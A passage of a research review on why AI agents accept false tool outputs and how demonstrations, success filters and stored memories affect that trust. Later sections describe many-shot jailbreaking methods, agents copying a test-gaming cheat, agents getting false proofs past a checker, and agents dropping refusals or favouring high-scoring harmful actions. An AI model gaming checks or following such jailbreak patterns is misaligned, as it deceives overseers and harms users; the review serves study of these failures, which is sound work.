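Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same false content in three ways: through a tool, as information from the user, or under a heading that marked it as context.

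| Content | Adoption via tool | Adoption via user | Adoption via context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Models were no more likely to believe search results and reports when they came from a tool. This fits Bronder's finding that a model adopted a false code from plain text about as readily as from a tool result. The conditions in the code executor comparison differed in more than the source, so the large effect that appeared there may not come from the tool itself. Agents with the executor were instructed to use it and had written the program themselves, while agents without it probably did the sum on their own. A model can give a number as its answer in one setting that it would reject in another, but this comparison can't isolate which part of the setting is responsible.

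### Attempts to reduce reliance

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions, which told the agent to compare the tool output with what it already knew, verify a conflicting output with a different tool call, or disclose any conflict to the user. The table shows the change in adoption on matched items in percentage points and, in brackets, the change in accuracy when the tool was right.

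| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 (−3.3) | −9.8 (−4.5) | −9.0 (+0.2) |
| Verify | −4.0 (−0.1) | −4.0 (+1.8) | −9.8 (+0.1) |
| Disclose | −2.9 (−0.9) | −1.0 (−1.8) | −1.6 (+0.1) |

Asking agents to compare also made some of them doubt correct outputs. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results, for example, fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Asking agents to verify better balanced doubt of wrong outputs with trust in correct ones. It lowered overall adoption rates from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the executor. Verifying might work better outside the experiment, where a second search could find the correct answer.

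Labels had less effect. Marking search results as low-reliability and telling the model to consider the label reduced adoption by 4.0 points. Marking them as highly reliable made no clear difference. Without the instruction to consider labels, no label had a clear effect on average. Attributing a false result to Reuters rather than Reddit also made little difference (72.2% and 72.0%).

The training experiments come closest to the question about success filters. Yang and colleagues trained three models on 194 successful search runs in which every tool output was correct. They then repeated the training from scratch with 64 more successful runs, in which the agent had resisted a false output. They also tried preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same false output and favours the one that resists it, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or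 not the tool is right. Adoption changed by the following number of points:

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with correct outputs | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| The same, plus runs that resisted false outputs | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| Preference training | −4.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

In the top row, adoption rose in one model, fell in another and barely changed in the third, so successful runs with sound outputs did not reliably teach models to trust tools. Adding the runs that showed resistance helped two models slightly but made Gemma 10.5 points worse than training without them. This suggests that a few good examples of scepticism won't reliably solve the problem.

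The result doesn't transfer directly to demonstrations, because they don't change a model's parameters as training does. Qwen3-30B also produced all the training runs, so the other two models were learning to imitate a different model. After training on the successful runs, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with correct search results fell by 11 points, and its higher adoption rate may be part of the same general decline in performance.

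Finally, Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of three models to tell false executor outputs from correct ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model accepted both. They then tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to that activity while the model writes. At a low setting, Qwen3-30B's adoption fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy with false outputs rose from 23% to 29%. At the highest setting, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell from 100% to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, the low setting reduced adoption by three percentage points and accuracy with false outputs by ten. The models' activity evidently reflects the difference between correct and false outputs, but steering it doesn't reliably produce good judgement.

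### Do stronger models defer more?

In the comparisons above, larger models usually adopted false tool outputs less often than smaller ones from the same family. For instance, Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of false sub-agent claims, compared with 61.4% for Gemma-4-12B. Exceptions include GPT-OSS-120B, which did slightly worse than GPT-OSS-20B with the code executor.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model that classified each paper partly by its citation links to other papers. Agents built on Qwen2.5 models gave the same answer as the network 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. The tool could also return a score indicating that its label might be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model made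 a single call, read the label and stopped.

There are several reasons why the two results might differ:

- Wang and Vemuri's models are much smaller than those in the broader study. Nearly all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the smallest of these three often departed from the network only to give a worse answer. The trend may reflect models learning to use a tool competently, not losing their scepticism.
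- Agreement counts correct tool outputs as well as wrong ones. A model that becomes better at using correct outputs will agree more often, whereas the adoption rate would not change.
- Larger models knew more of the answers in the broader study. In the graph task, the 7-billion model working alone was right 16% to 42% of the time, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours. The network was right 30% to 71% of the time, so deferring to it was usually wise.
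- The prompt told the agents to consult tools before answering, and the effect was weaker outside the Qwen family. Agents built on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the network 53% and 60% of the time. They were also less accurate than the network.

Wang and Vemuri measure the cost of deference as the gap between the agent and an ideal selector, which picks the best available answer for each paper:

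$$\text{gap} = \text{acc}(\text{best of } A_1, A_2, A_4) - \text{acc}(A_1).$$

Here $A_1$ is the agent with the network, $A_2$ is an agent that can look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and $A_4$ is an agent with no tool. For papers that mostly share their neighbours' subject, the gap grew from 0.12 with the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.22 with the 7-billion-parameter model. But the agent with the network couldn't look up the neighbours' subjects, so part of this gap comes from lacking the lookup tool rather than from trusting the network. The study shows that an agent can pass on a tool's label almost every time without looking at an available warning, but it doesn't establish that scepticism declines as models improve.

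### Confidence after searching and after running code

An agent that defers to a tool might at least report that it is unsure. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested this by averaging the confidence that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, stated for its wrong answers:

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\hat p_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the stated confidence and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set of questions that the model got wrong in every set-up. On one set of factual questions, the average was 0.879 without tools, 0.901 with web search and 0.948 after reinforcement learning with search. On a set of maths problems, it went the other way, from 0.971 without tools to 0.913 with code execution and 0.890 after reinforcement learning.

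Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often crashes, so the model can detect the problem, whereas a search nearly always returns something, however poor. This seems plausible, though the two tools were also tested on different subjects, search on general knowledge and code on maths. The feedback explanation would also account for why code execution gave little protection in the broader study, where the executor returned wrong numbers without any error message.

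The training result complicates the case against success filters. Both forms of reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, yet confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Selecting for success may therefore have different effects depending on how visibly a tool fails. Xuan and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by scoring the stated confidence $q$ as well:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is correct},\\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}.\end{cases}$$

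A confident error now carries a larger penalty than a doubtful one. On the factual questions, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.303, while accuracy rose slightly.

### When a check is worth its cost

A low adoption rate says nothing about how much an agent spends on checking. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, measured this with 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. In each scenario it makes three decisions in turn, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test or help the partner improve. Because the rules give every cost and probability, Chu and Huang could calculate the expected cost of an action $a$ after a history $h$:

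$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid h,a]+\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\,V_{t+1}(h,a,o).$$

The first term is the immediate cost. The second averages the later costs over the possible observations $o$, assuming the best choices from then on. A test is worth buying only if it lowers later costs by more than its price. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and saved 0.046.

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios, so current models can be well calibrated when they know the rules. Other models tested too often. In 32 scenarios where no test was worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Skipping a worthwhile test was less common. In 42 scenarios where a test was worth its price, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it in 8 and Qwen3.8 27B in 5.

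Claude Sonnet 5 was also in the search test, where it adopted false answers in 59% of runs. It made unnecessary checks when the prompt told it that a partner might fail, but often accepted falsehoods when nothing in the prompt raised the possibility, so it can't be described as simply trusting or sceptical. The tasks are very different (Chu and Huang's partners are simulated and the models call no real tools), but the contrast suggests that a prompt that draws attention to possible failure could lead a model to check needlessly.

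### A broken calculator, with and without examples

To test how far an unreliable tool could mislead a model, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with a calculator's answer, which was sometimes wrong by a digit, an order of magnitude or a sign. GPT-3.5 solved 85.3% of the problems without the calculator, using step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. It solved 98.7% with correct calculator answers and 22.7% with wrong ones. GPT-4 fell only to 76.0% with wrong answers.

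GPT-3.5 was better at recognising a bad answer than at replacing it. When Sun and colleagues asked it only to accept or reject the calculator's output, it was right 79% of the time on an even mix of good and bad outputs. Warning the model that the tool could be wrong also helped, raising its accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

Worked examples had a surprisingly uneven effect, even without a warning. Adding them to the step-by-step prompt changed accuracy against the broken calculator as follows:

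| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 90% |
| Command-R | 29% | 11% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 94% |

Command-R's drop doesn't look like a general problem with learning from examples, because examples raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 63.3% when it had no calculator. The examples may have taught Command-R to copy the calculator's answer and GPT-3.5 to redo the sum. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the calculator in the examples was right or wrong, so we can't tell the effect of seeing a tool fail from the effect of seeing the arithmetic written out.

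## Prompt experiments on belief and compliance

An earlier experiment on reading comprehension varied whether the passages in the examples were true. Surprisingly, examples with false passages made models rely on passages much more, while examples with true ones often made them rely on passages less. Other experiments tested compliance by showing a model an assistant doing something the model's training discourages, then counting how often the model did the same. None of these experiments used demonstrations of an agent handling tool outputs, so some of the findings apply to tools only by analogy.

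### Examples that contradict what a model knows

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted models to answer from a supplied passage even when it conflicts with what they learned in training, because learned facts go out of date. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B questions that the model could answer unaided, each with a passage in which a wrong name replaced the right one. For instance, one passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl half-time show.

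Zhou and colleagues gave the model either no demonstrations or up to 16, chosen for their similarity to the question. Factual demonstrations paired a true passage with its true answer, while counterfactual ones paired an altered passage with the false answer it supported. The table shows how often the model's response contained the false answer from the passage and how often it contained the true one from memory.

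| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5, from passage | GPT-3.5, from memory | Llama-2, from passage | Llama-2, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 32.1% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
| Factual | 43.3% | 49.4% | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Counterfactual | 86.9% | 6.5% | 84.4% | 7.8% |

Because the models knew the true answers, the share of responses that followed the passage is in effect the rate at which the passage overrode their knowledge. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5's rate was 59%, close to the 56.4% average that Yang and colleagues later found for web search. Counterfactual demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's rate by 28 points, and factual ones lowered it by 16.

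Zhou and colleagues summarise these figures as a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute. For GPT-3.5 it was 35.2% without demonstrations, 53.3% with factual ones and 7.0% with counterfactual ones. Rewording the prompt also helped. Presenting the passage as something "Bob said", and asking for the answer in Bob's opinion, cut the ratio to 11.0% without demonstrations. Adding factual demonstrations then pushed it back up to 32.1%. Across five wordings and both models, factual demonstrations raised the ratio in nine of ten comparisons, the exception being Llama-2 with the plain wording used for the table.

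Zhou and colleagues suggest that the harm came from the source of the questions. They were drawn from Wikipedia and mostly concern well-known facts, so a model can answer the demonstrations without reading the passages and may treat the next question the same way. The harm did not extend to a second task, in which the model had to identify how two people or organisations in a passage were related. On that task, factual demonstrations lowered Llama-2's ratio with every wording and had small, mixed effects on GPT-3.5's. Counterfactual demonstrations lowered the ratio in both models.

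### What this does to the argument from selection

In the selection argument, a model might learn one of two rules from successful runs, either to accept every tool output or to accept only sound ones. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a third, which is to answer from memory regardless of the passage. A demonstration in which the passage and memory agree fits all three. On the Bayesian account, examples that fit every rule equally well should not change how much a model relies on the passage, yet GPT-3.5's reliance fell. A model may therefore learn little trust in tools from a prompt full of runs in which the tool was right, and the simple form of the selection argument looks too pessimistic.

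That applies mainly to lookups of facts the model could produce without the tool. Agents usually call a tool for information they don't have, such as the contents of a supplier's email, so a successful run shows that the answer must have come from the tool. Such demonstrations may well increase reliance on tools, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them separately.

The counterfactual demonstrations are more worrying because some selection rules would produce them. For example, Khattab and colleagues' filter for unlabelled questions would keep a run in which the agent repeated a false tool output. If the model would have answered correctly without the tool, that run works as a counterfactual demonstration, and a prompt full of such runs could make the model much more likely to repeat false tool outputs. Zhou and colleagues' counterfactual condition used only counterfactual demonstrations,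 so the effect of one or two among many sound runs is unknown.

Counterfactual demonstrations did not lower GPT-3.5's accuracy when the passage was true. Its responses contained the right answer 93.6% of the time with these demonstrations and 92.1% with none. But a model that always copies the passage would do well on both tests, so neither would reveal credulity.

A separate test did reward doubt, using 113 questions about recent news. The retrieved documents sometimes lacked the answer, and the correct response was then "I don't know". Three demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 73.5%, and it still got every answerable one right. Llama-2's accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 14.3% to 69.4%, but on the answerable ones it fell from 88.7% to 56.5%. The examples helped GPT-3.5 recognise missing information, but they seem to have mostly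 taught Llama-2 to say "I don't know" more often. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes two similar failures, ignoring the context and following it too closely, which persisted across prompting strategies and further training.

Whether a model trusts a passage also depends on how well it knows the fact. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), the prompt contained a few random examples followed by a question and a false passage. When the model knew the fact well, it soon rejected the passage as the error grew. It followed the passage more than 70% of the time if it knew the fact weakly or not at all, however extreme the error. The model then has little knowledge to compare with the passage, so a demonstration of scepticism would have to show it checking another source.

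### Examples with something to ignore

Demonstrations can also contain text that the model should disregard. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, and accuracy fell sharply even on problems that the models could otherwise solve. Including irrelevant sentences in the worked examples made the models more robust to them and did not lower accuracy on problems without them.

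Clean examples plus the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" matched or beat the examples with distractions, whereas a general instruction to solve maths problems made little difference. The model may therefore have learned from the examples with distractions that it was allowed to skip text, more than how to judge which text to skip. That permission is less useful against a false tool output, because a distraction is visibly irrelevant to the question, while the supplier's wrong total is what the user asked about. This may be why the instructions that Yang and colleagues tried cut adoption by ten points at most.

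Distracting sentences are harder for models to ignore when they are on the same subject as the problem. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a 2024 benchmark that added such sentences to problems, often with numbers in them. They lowered accuracy even in the larger and more advanced models of the time.

### Stating how far to trust a source

If the examples mainly convey how to treat a source, a developer could state it directly instead. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured how much such a statement matters in six open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. They took prompts that told the model to answer from a passage and either reversed the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, or swapped the passage for an unrelated one.

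When the passage contradicted a fact the model remembered, replacing it with an unrelated passage shifted the log odds between the two answers 7.3 times as much as reversing the instruction did. Part of this difference is expected, because the unrelated passage doesn't contain the original passage's answer. Reversing the instruction still changed the odds by a factor of about 4 in the least sensitive model and over 4,000 in the most sensitive. The instruction had less effect when the passage and the model's memory agreed.

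A precise statement of reliability works less well than it should. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with the prediction of a source that was right with a stated probability $r$ and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the prediction should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

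At $r = 25\%$ this is zero, because the source is only guessing. At $r = 0$ the suggested answer must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially toward the suggestion in both cases. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), discussing an earlier benchmark, distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to act on a correct judgement. Here the prompt stated the source's reliability, so the models failed in the second way. Demonstrations that teach an agent that a tool is unreliable could fail in the same way unless they also show what to do about it.

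### How compliance grows with the number of examples

The experiments on compliance show more clearly how an effect builds up as examples accumulate. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with examples of an assistant going along with requests that models normally refuse, and then made a new request of that kind. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, and 256 worked consistently. The relationship followed a power law:

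$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side falls as the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely. $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the model learns from additional examples, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches as $n$ grows. For illustration, if $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the typical probability is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, with one example, 14% with four, 37% with 16 and 61% with 64. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the left side, so behaviour that looks absent at first can become common without any change in the rule.

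Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) reports the same form of curve in harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, and presents it as a general property of in-context learning. Reliance on tool outputs might therefore grow in the same way, though nobody seems to have measured it. It would start from a much higher level, because most models already accept a large share of false tool outputs. Examples of successful runs therefore have less room to increase reliance than jailbreaking examples have to increase compliance with harmful requests, which models are trained to refuse. Obeying commands in tool outputs is closer to the jailbreaking case, because developers train models against it.

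The variety of the examples also mattered. When Anil and colleagues tested requests involving deception, examples drawn only from discrimination had no effect, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. By analogy, an agent may be more likely to accept a new tool's outputs unchecked if it has seen this done in a varied set of demonstrations rather than with only one tool. If so, developers who choose runs to cover many steps and apps, as Gupta and colleagues did, would get better coverage but also a more general habit of accepting outputs unchecked, if none of the runs include checks.

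Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, also found the power law in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were able to flatten the curve through training. Anil and colleagues had found that standard safety training lowered the initial probability of a harmful response without slowing the rate at which examples raised it. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, many of which showed an assistant behaving badly repeatedly and then responding properly at the end. For examples of insulting the user, this changed the slope on their scale from −0.013 to 0.001. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, so training can apparently reduce one kind of imitation without reducing others. However, their test prompts held at most 48 examples, and Anil and colleagues had found that training a model to resist many-shot jailbreaks did not protect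 it once the prompts were long enough.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

A model might learn several things from examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated two possibilities by mixing these examples with others in which the assistant answered ordinary requests. If models learn only that the assistant always complies, both types of example should have the same effect on a later harmful request.

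They did not in any of the four open models tested, although the difference was small in GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel estimated the separate effects with

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1),$$

where $P$ is the probability of complying with the harmful request, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples make the model more likely to refuse. It was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. With natural logarithms, 31 harmless examples would roughly halve the odds that Gemma complies ($32^{-0.20} \approx 0.5$). OLMo-3.1-32B showed no clear effect, and GPT-OSS-20B a very slight one in the other direction (+0.03).

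By analogy, showing an agent runs in which it accepts sound tool outputs does not necessarily teach it to accept unsound ones, because models seem to notice what the assistant complies with, not only that it complies. The analogy is weakest for false outputs that look plausible, which is also where it matters most. A harmful request is recognisably harmful, but a false total looks just like a true one, so an agent may be unable to tell that the new case differs from its examples. A planted command to forward a mailbox is easier to recognise.

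Training changed how the examples generalised. In a version of OLMo that had completed only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, harmless examples increased harmful compliance ($\beta_2 = +0.09$). This effect disappeared after preference training. The same demonstrations could therefore lead two models to treat tools differently, even if the models are equally good at the task.

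Dai and Patel also varied the order, using 32 examples of each kind. Compliance was higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first, by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Moving them from the beginning to the middle made almost no difference, so compliance depended on whether any were near the final request. If this holds for tool use, the last run in a prompt should be chosen most carefully, but ranking by similarity doesn't guarantee that the agent in that run was careful.

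Finally, models can copy an example's format without copying its behaviour. When every example response began with "Answer:", Llama used that opening in 86.9% of its refusals. By contrast, when the examples opened by agreeing to help, Gemma copied the opening in 52.1% of the responses in which it complied and in 0.1% of its refusals. So a developer can't assume that an agent that copies the format of its demonstrations has also learned from them how much to trust tools.

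### One refusal at the end

A single contrary example can have a large effect if it comes late enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed safety demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to prompts that contained many harmful examples. With 32 harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on where they put it:

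| Position of the safety demonstration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the request to be answered | 4.2% |

The rate stayed about as low with up to 256 harmful examples. The added example did not make the model refuse everything. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

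The last position is unusual for a demonstration because it comes after the task. Chen and colleagues did not test the position just before the task, where a developer's final demonstration would normally go, so their result doesn't show that one careful run at the end of a set would outweigh the rest. A demonstration in the last position is more like a reminder that follows a tool output, a placement that also matters for defences against planted commands.

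Their explanation is that examples act like small training steps. Harmful examples push the model's internal representation of a request $x$ one way, and the safety demonstration pushes it back:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

This doesn't explain the table well, because the sum has no term for position, which accounted for most of the difference. These models also process text in order, so an example placed after the request can change what the model writes next but not how it represented the request.

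### When a record marks a cheat as accepted

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told the model whether its examples had succeeded, which none of the experiments described so far did. He ran 17 experiments and fixed their designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails, and instructions not to write code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

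Agents in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. They opened it with a file-reading tool, so both the example and its label reached them as tool output. The share of agents that cheated rose steeply with the first accepted cheat in the file:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
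| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

This is a much faster response than in many-shot jailbreaking, where five examples had no effect. One likely reason is that the cheat showed the agent how to pass a test it could not pass honestly.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and varied the verdict on it in the record. The odds that an agent copied the cheat were 22 times higher when the record showed it as accepted than when the record showed it as rejected, showed the acceptance as reversed, or gave no verdict. Adding one line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This finding applies to demonstrations more directly than the others here, because it shows that evidence of an example's success can change how readily an agent imitates it, even when the example is identical. A developer who introduces demonstrations as "successful past runs"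 may lead the agent to give more weight to everything in them, including any unchecked tool output.

The label accounted for only part of the effect. With an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents copied it. That fell to 74 without the labels, and to 68 without a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone and had no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

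Marking an example as a failure gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows a method that works. This supports using success filters, which would remove the failed example altogether. It is also a reason for caution about teaching scepticism by showing an agent being fooled and labelling the run as bad. A header stating that the record was for information only also had little effect, lowering GPT-4.1's copying from 86% to 80%.

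Good examples in the record also had little effect. Adding a note in which an honest agent declined to finish the task left copying almost unchanged, at 78 of 84. A warning in the team's chat had a much larger effect in a test where the record contained no verdicts, cutting cheating from 54 to 18 of 84. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

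The link to factual reliance is looser. Vaid's agents broke a rule they could see and stood to gain from it, whereas an agent that believes a false total breaks no rule and gains nothing. The cheat was also visible in the code. When an agent doesn't check a tool output, the only sign is the missing check, which is presumably harder to learn from one example.

Not all models respond this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. In an informal follow-up, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the hack, but it never removed it either.

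Where the example did lead agents to cheat, the cheating could carry over to a new problem. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

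A shared library of accepted work can keep exposing agents to the example itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a common library. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker and saved the method in its memory for future runs. Other agents found fraudulent proofs when they searched the library for good technique, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

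## Agents that reuse their own past runs

An agent with a memory can supply its own demonstrations by retrieving records of similar tasks it has finished. Some agents store whole runs, including tool outputs, while others store only notes or instructions that a model has drawn from those runs. Studies of agents that store only their successes come closest to showing how filtering demonstrations for success affects trust in tools, but none of them measures that trust directly. They measure task accuracy, refusal of harmful requests, checking before an irreversible action, or cheating, and some of these measures are much more informative about trust in tool outputs than others.

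### Storing every run or only the successes

The case for filtering past runs is strong. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared four rules for what an agent stores. They tested three agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini and started with 100 to 180 stored records. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, and sees four past runs as demonstrations for each question. Another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a network. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

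| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than adding none, clearly so for two of the agents. Storing only verified successes more than doubled the medical agent's accuracy. The language model was a weaker filter, and the driving agent did worse with it than with a fixed memory. Verifying successes the better way requires the right answers, which developers usually have for practice tasks but not for live work. Xiong and colleagues used this method to simulate a human reviewer, who would presumably make some mistakes.

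They explain the differences by what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. As the memory grows, the agent finds closer matches, so the quality of the stored runs matters more. The agent may repeat a mistake from a stored run and store the result, which makes further repetition more likely (error propagation). The best evidence for experience-following here is that the driving agent succeeded often on close matches when it had stored only verified runs, and much less often when it had stored bad ones too. Similar outputs alone are weak evidence, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

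All this favours a success filter. If an agent reports the supplier's wrong total of £3,800 and stores the run, it will probably treat the next similar email the same way, and a filter that knows the right answer would remove that run. But the filter would keep a run in which the agent copied a correct total without checking it, and experience-following suggests that the agent would repeat that habit too. Xiong and colleagues varied what the agents stored, which a test of the filter needs to do, but they measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so their results can't show whether the agents became more or less careful with tool outputs.

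Deleting a bad record may not get rid of its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule that an agent has inferred from its runs can come back after someone deletes it:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}.$$

A faulty rule $s_{\text{parent}}$ influences a run $e_j$, which joins the retrieved records $H$. When a model summarises those records, it writes a new rule, $s_{\text{candidate}}$, with the same fault. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Suppose an agent notes that suppliers' totals are reliable and stops adding up the items. Most of its later runs succeed, because most totals are right. If someone deletes the note, a model summarising those runs could easily write it again. Filtering for success wouldn't break this loop, because the filter would keep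 the successful runs in which the agent didn't add up the items.

Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier rules and later ones, which are consistent with error reproduction but don't prove it. They also tested a remedy, Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores its runs and their outcomes, writes any guidance afresh for each task and then discards it. Across three models and three benchmarks, this beat storing raw runs alone in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Storing inferred rules instead of raw runs was worse in seven of the nine and about equal in the other two.

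Anti-Persistence keeps failed runs along with successful ones. One of its settings writes warnings based on failures, using a success for contrast when the memory has one. So an agent can do well with failures in its memory, at least if each run is labeled with its outcome and the agent sees a lesson drawn from the failure instead of the run itself. The evaluation again measured task success.

### Repeating what scored well

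*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes in an agent's behaviour as it learns from its own experience. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a benchmark of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its runs. When then asked for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

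This loss of caution was unrelated to the work the agent had been learning from, and the argument from selection predicts something similar for trust in tools. But refusing a user's harmful request is a different habit from doubting a tool output, and a model could easily lose one and keep the other. The experiment also compared the strategies against an agent with no memory, so any long block of coding advice might have had some of the same effect.

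Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent sees a history of past actions and the feedback on each, then handles a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose what had scored well in the past, against the interests of the user or the business, in over 60% of cases, but none did so without the history. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the results don't measure how often agents build misleading records themselves.

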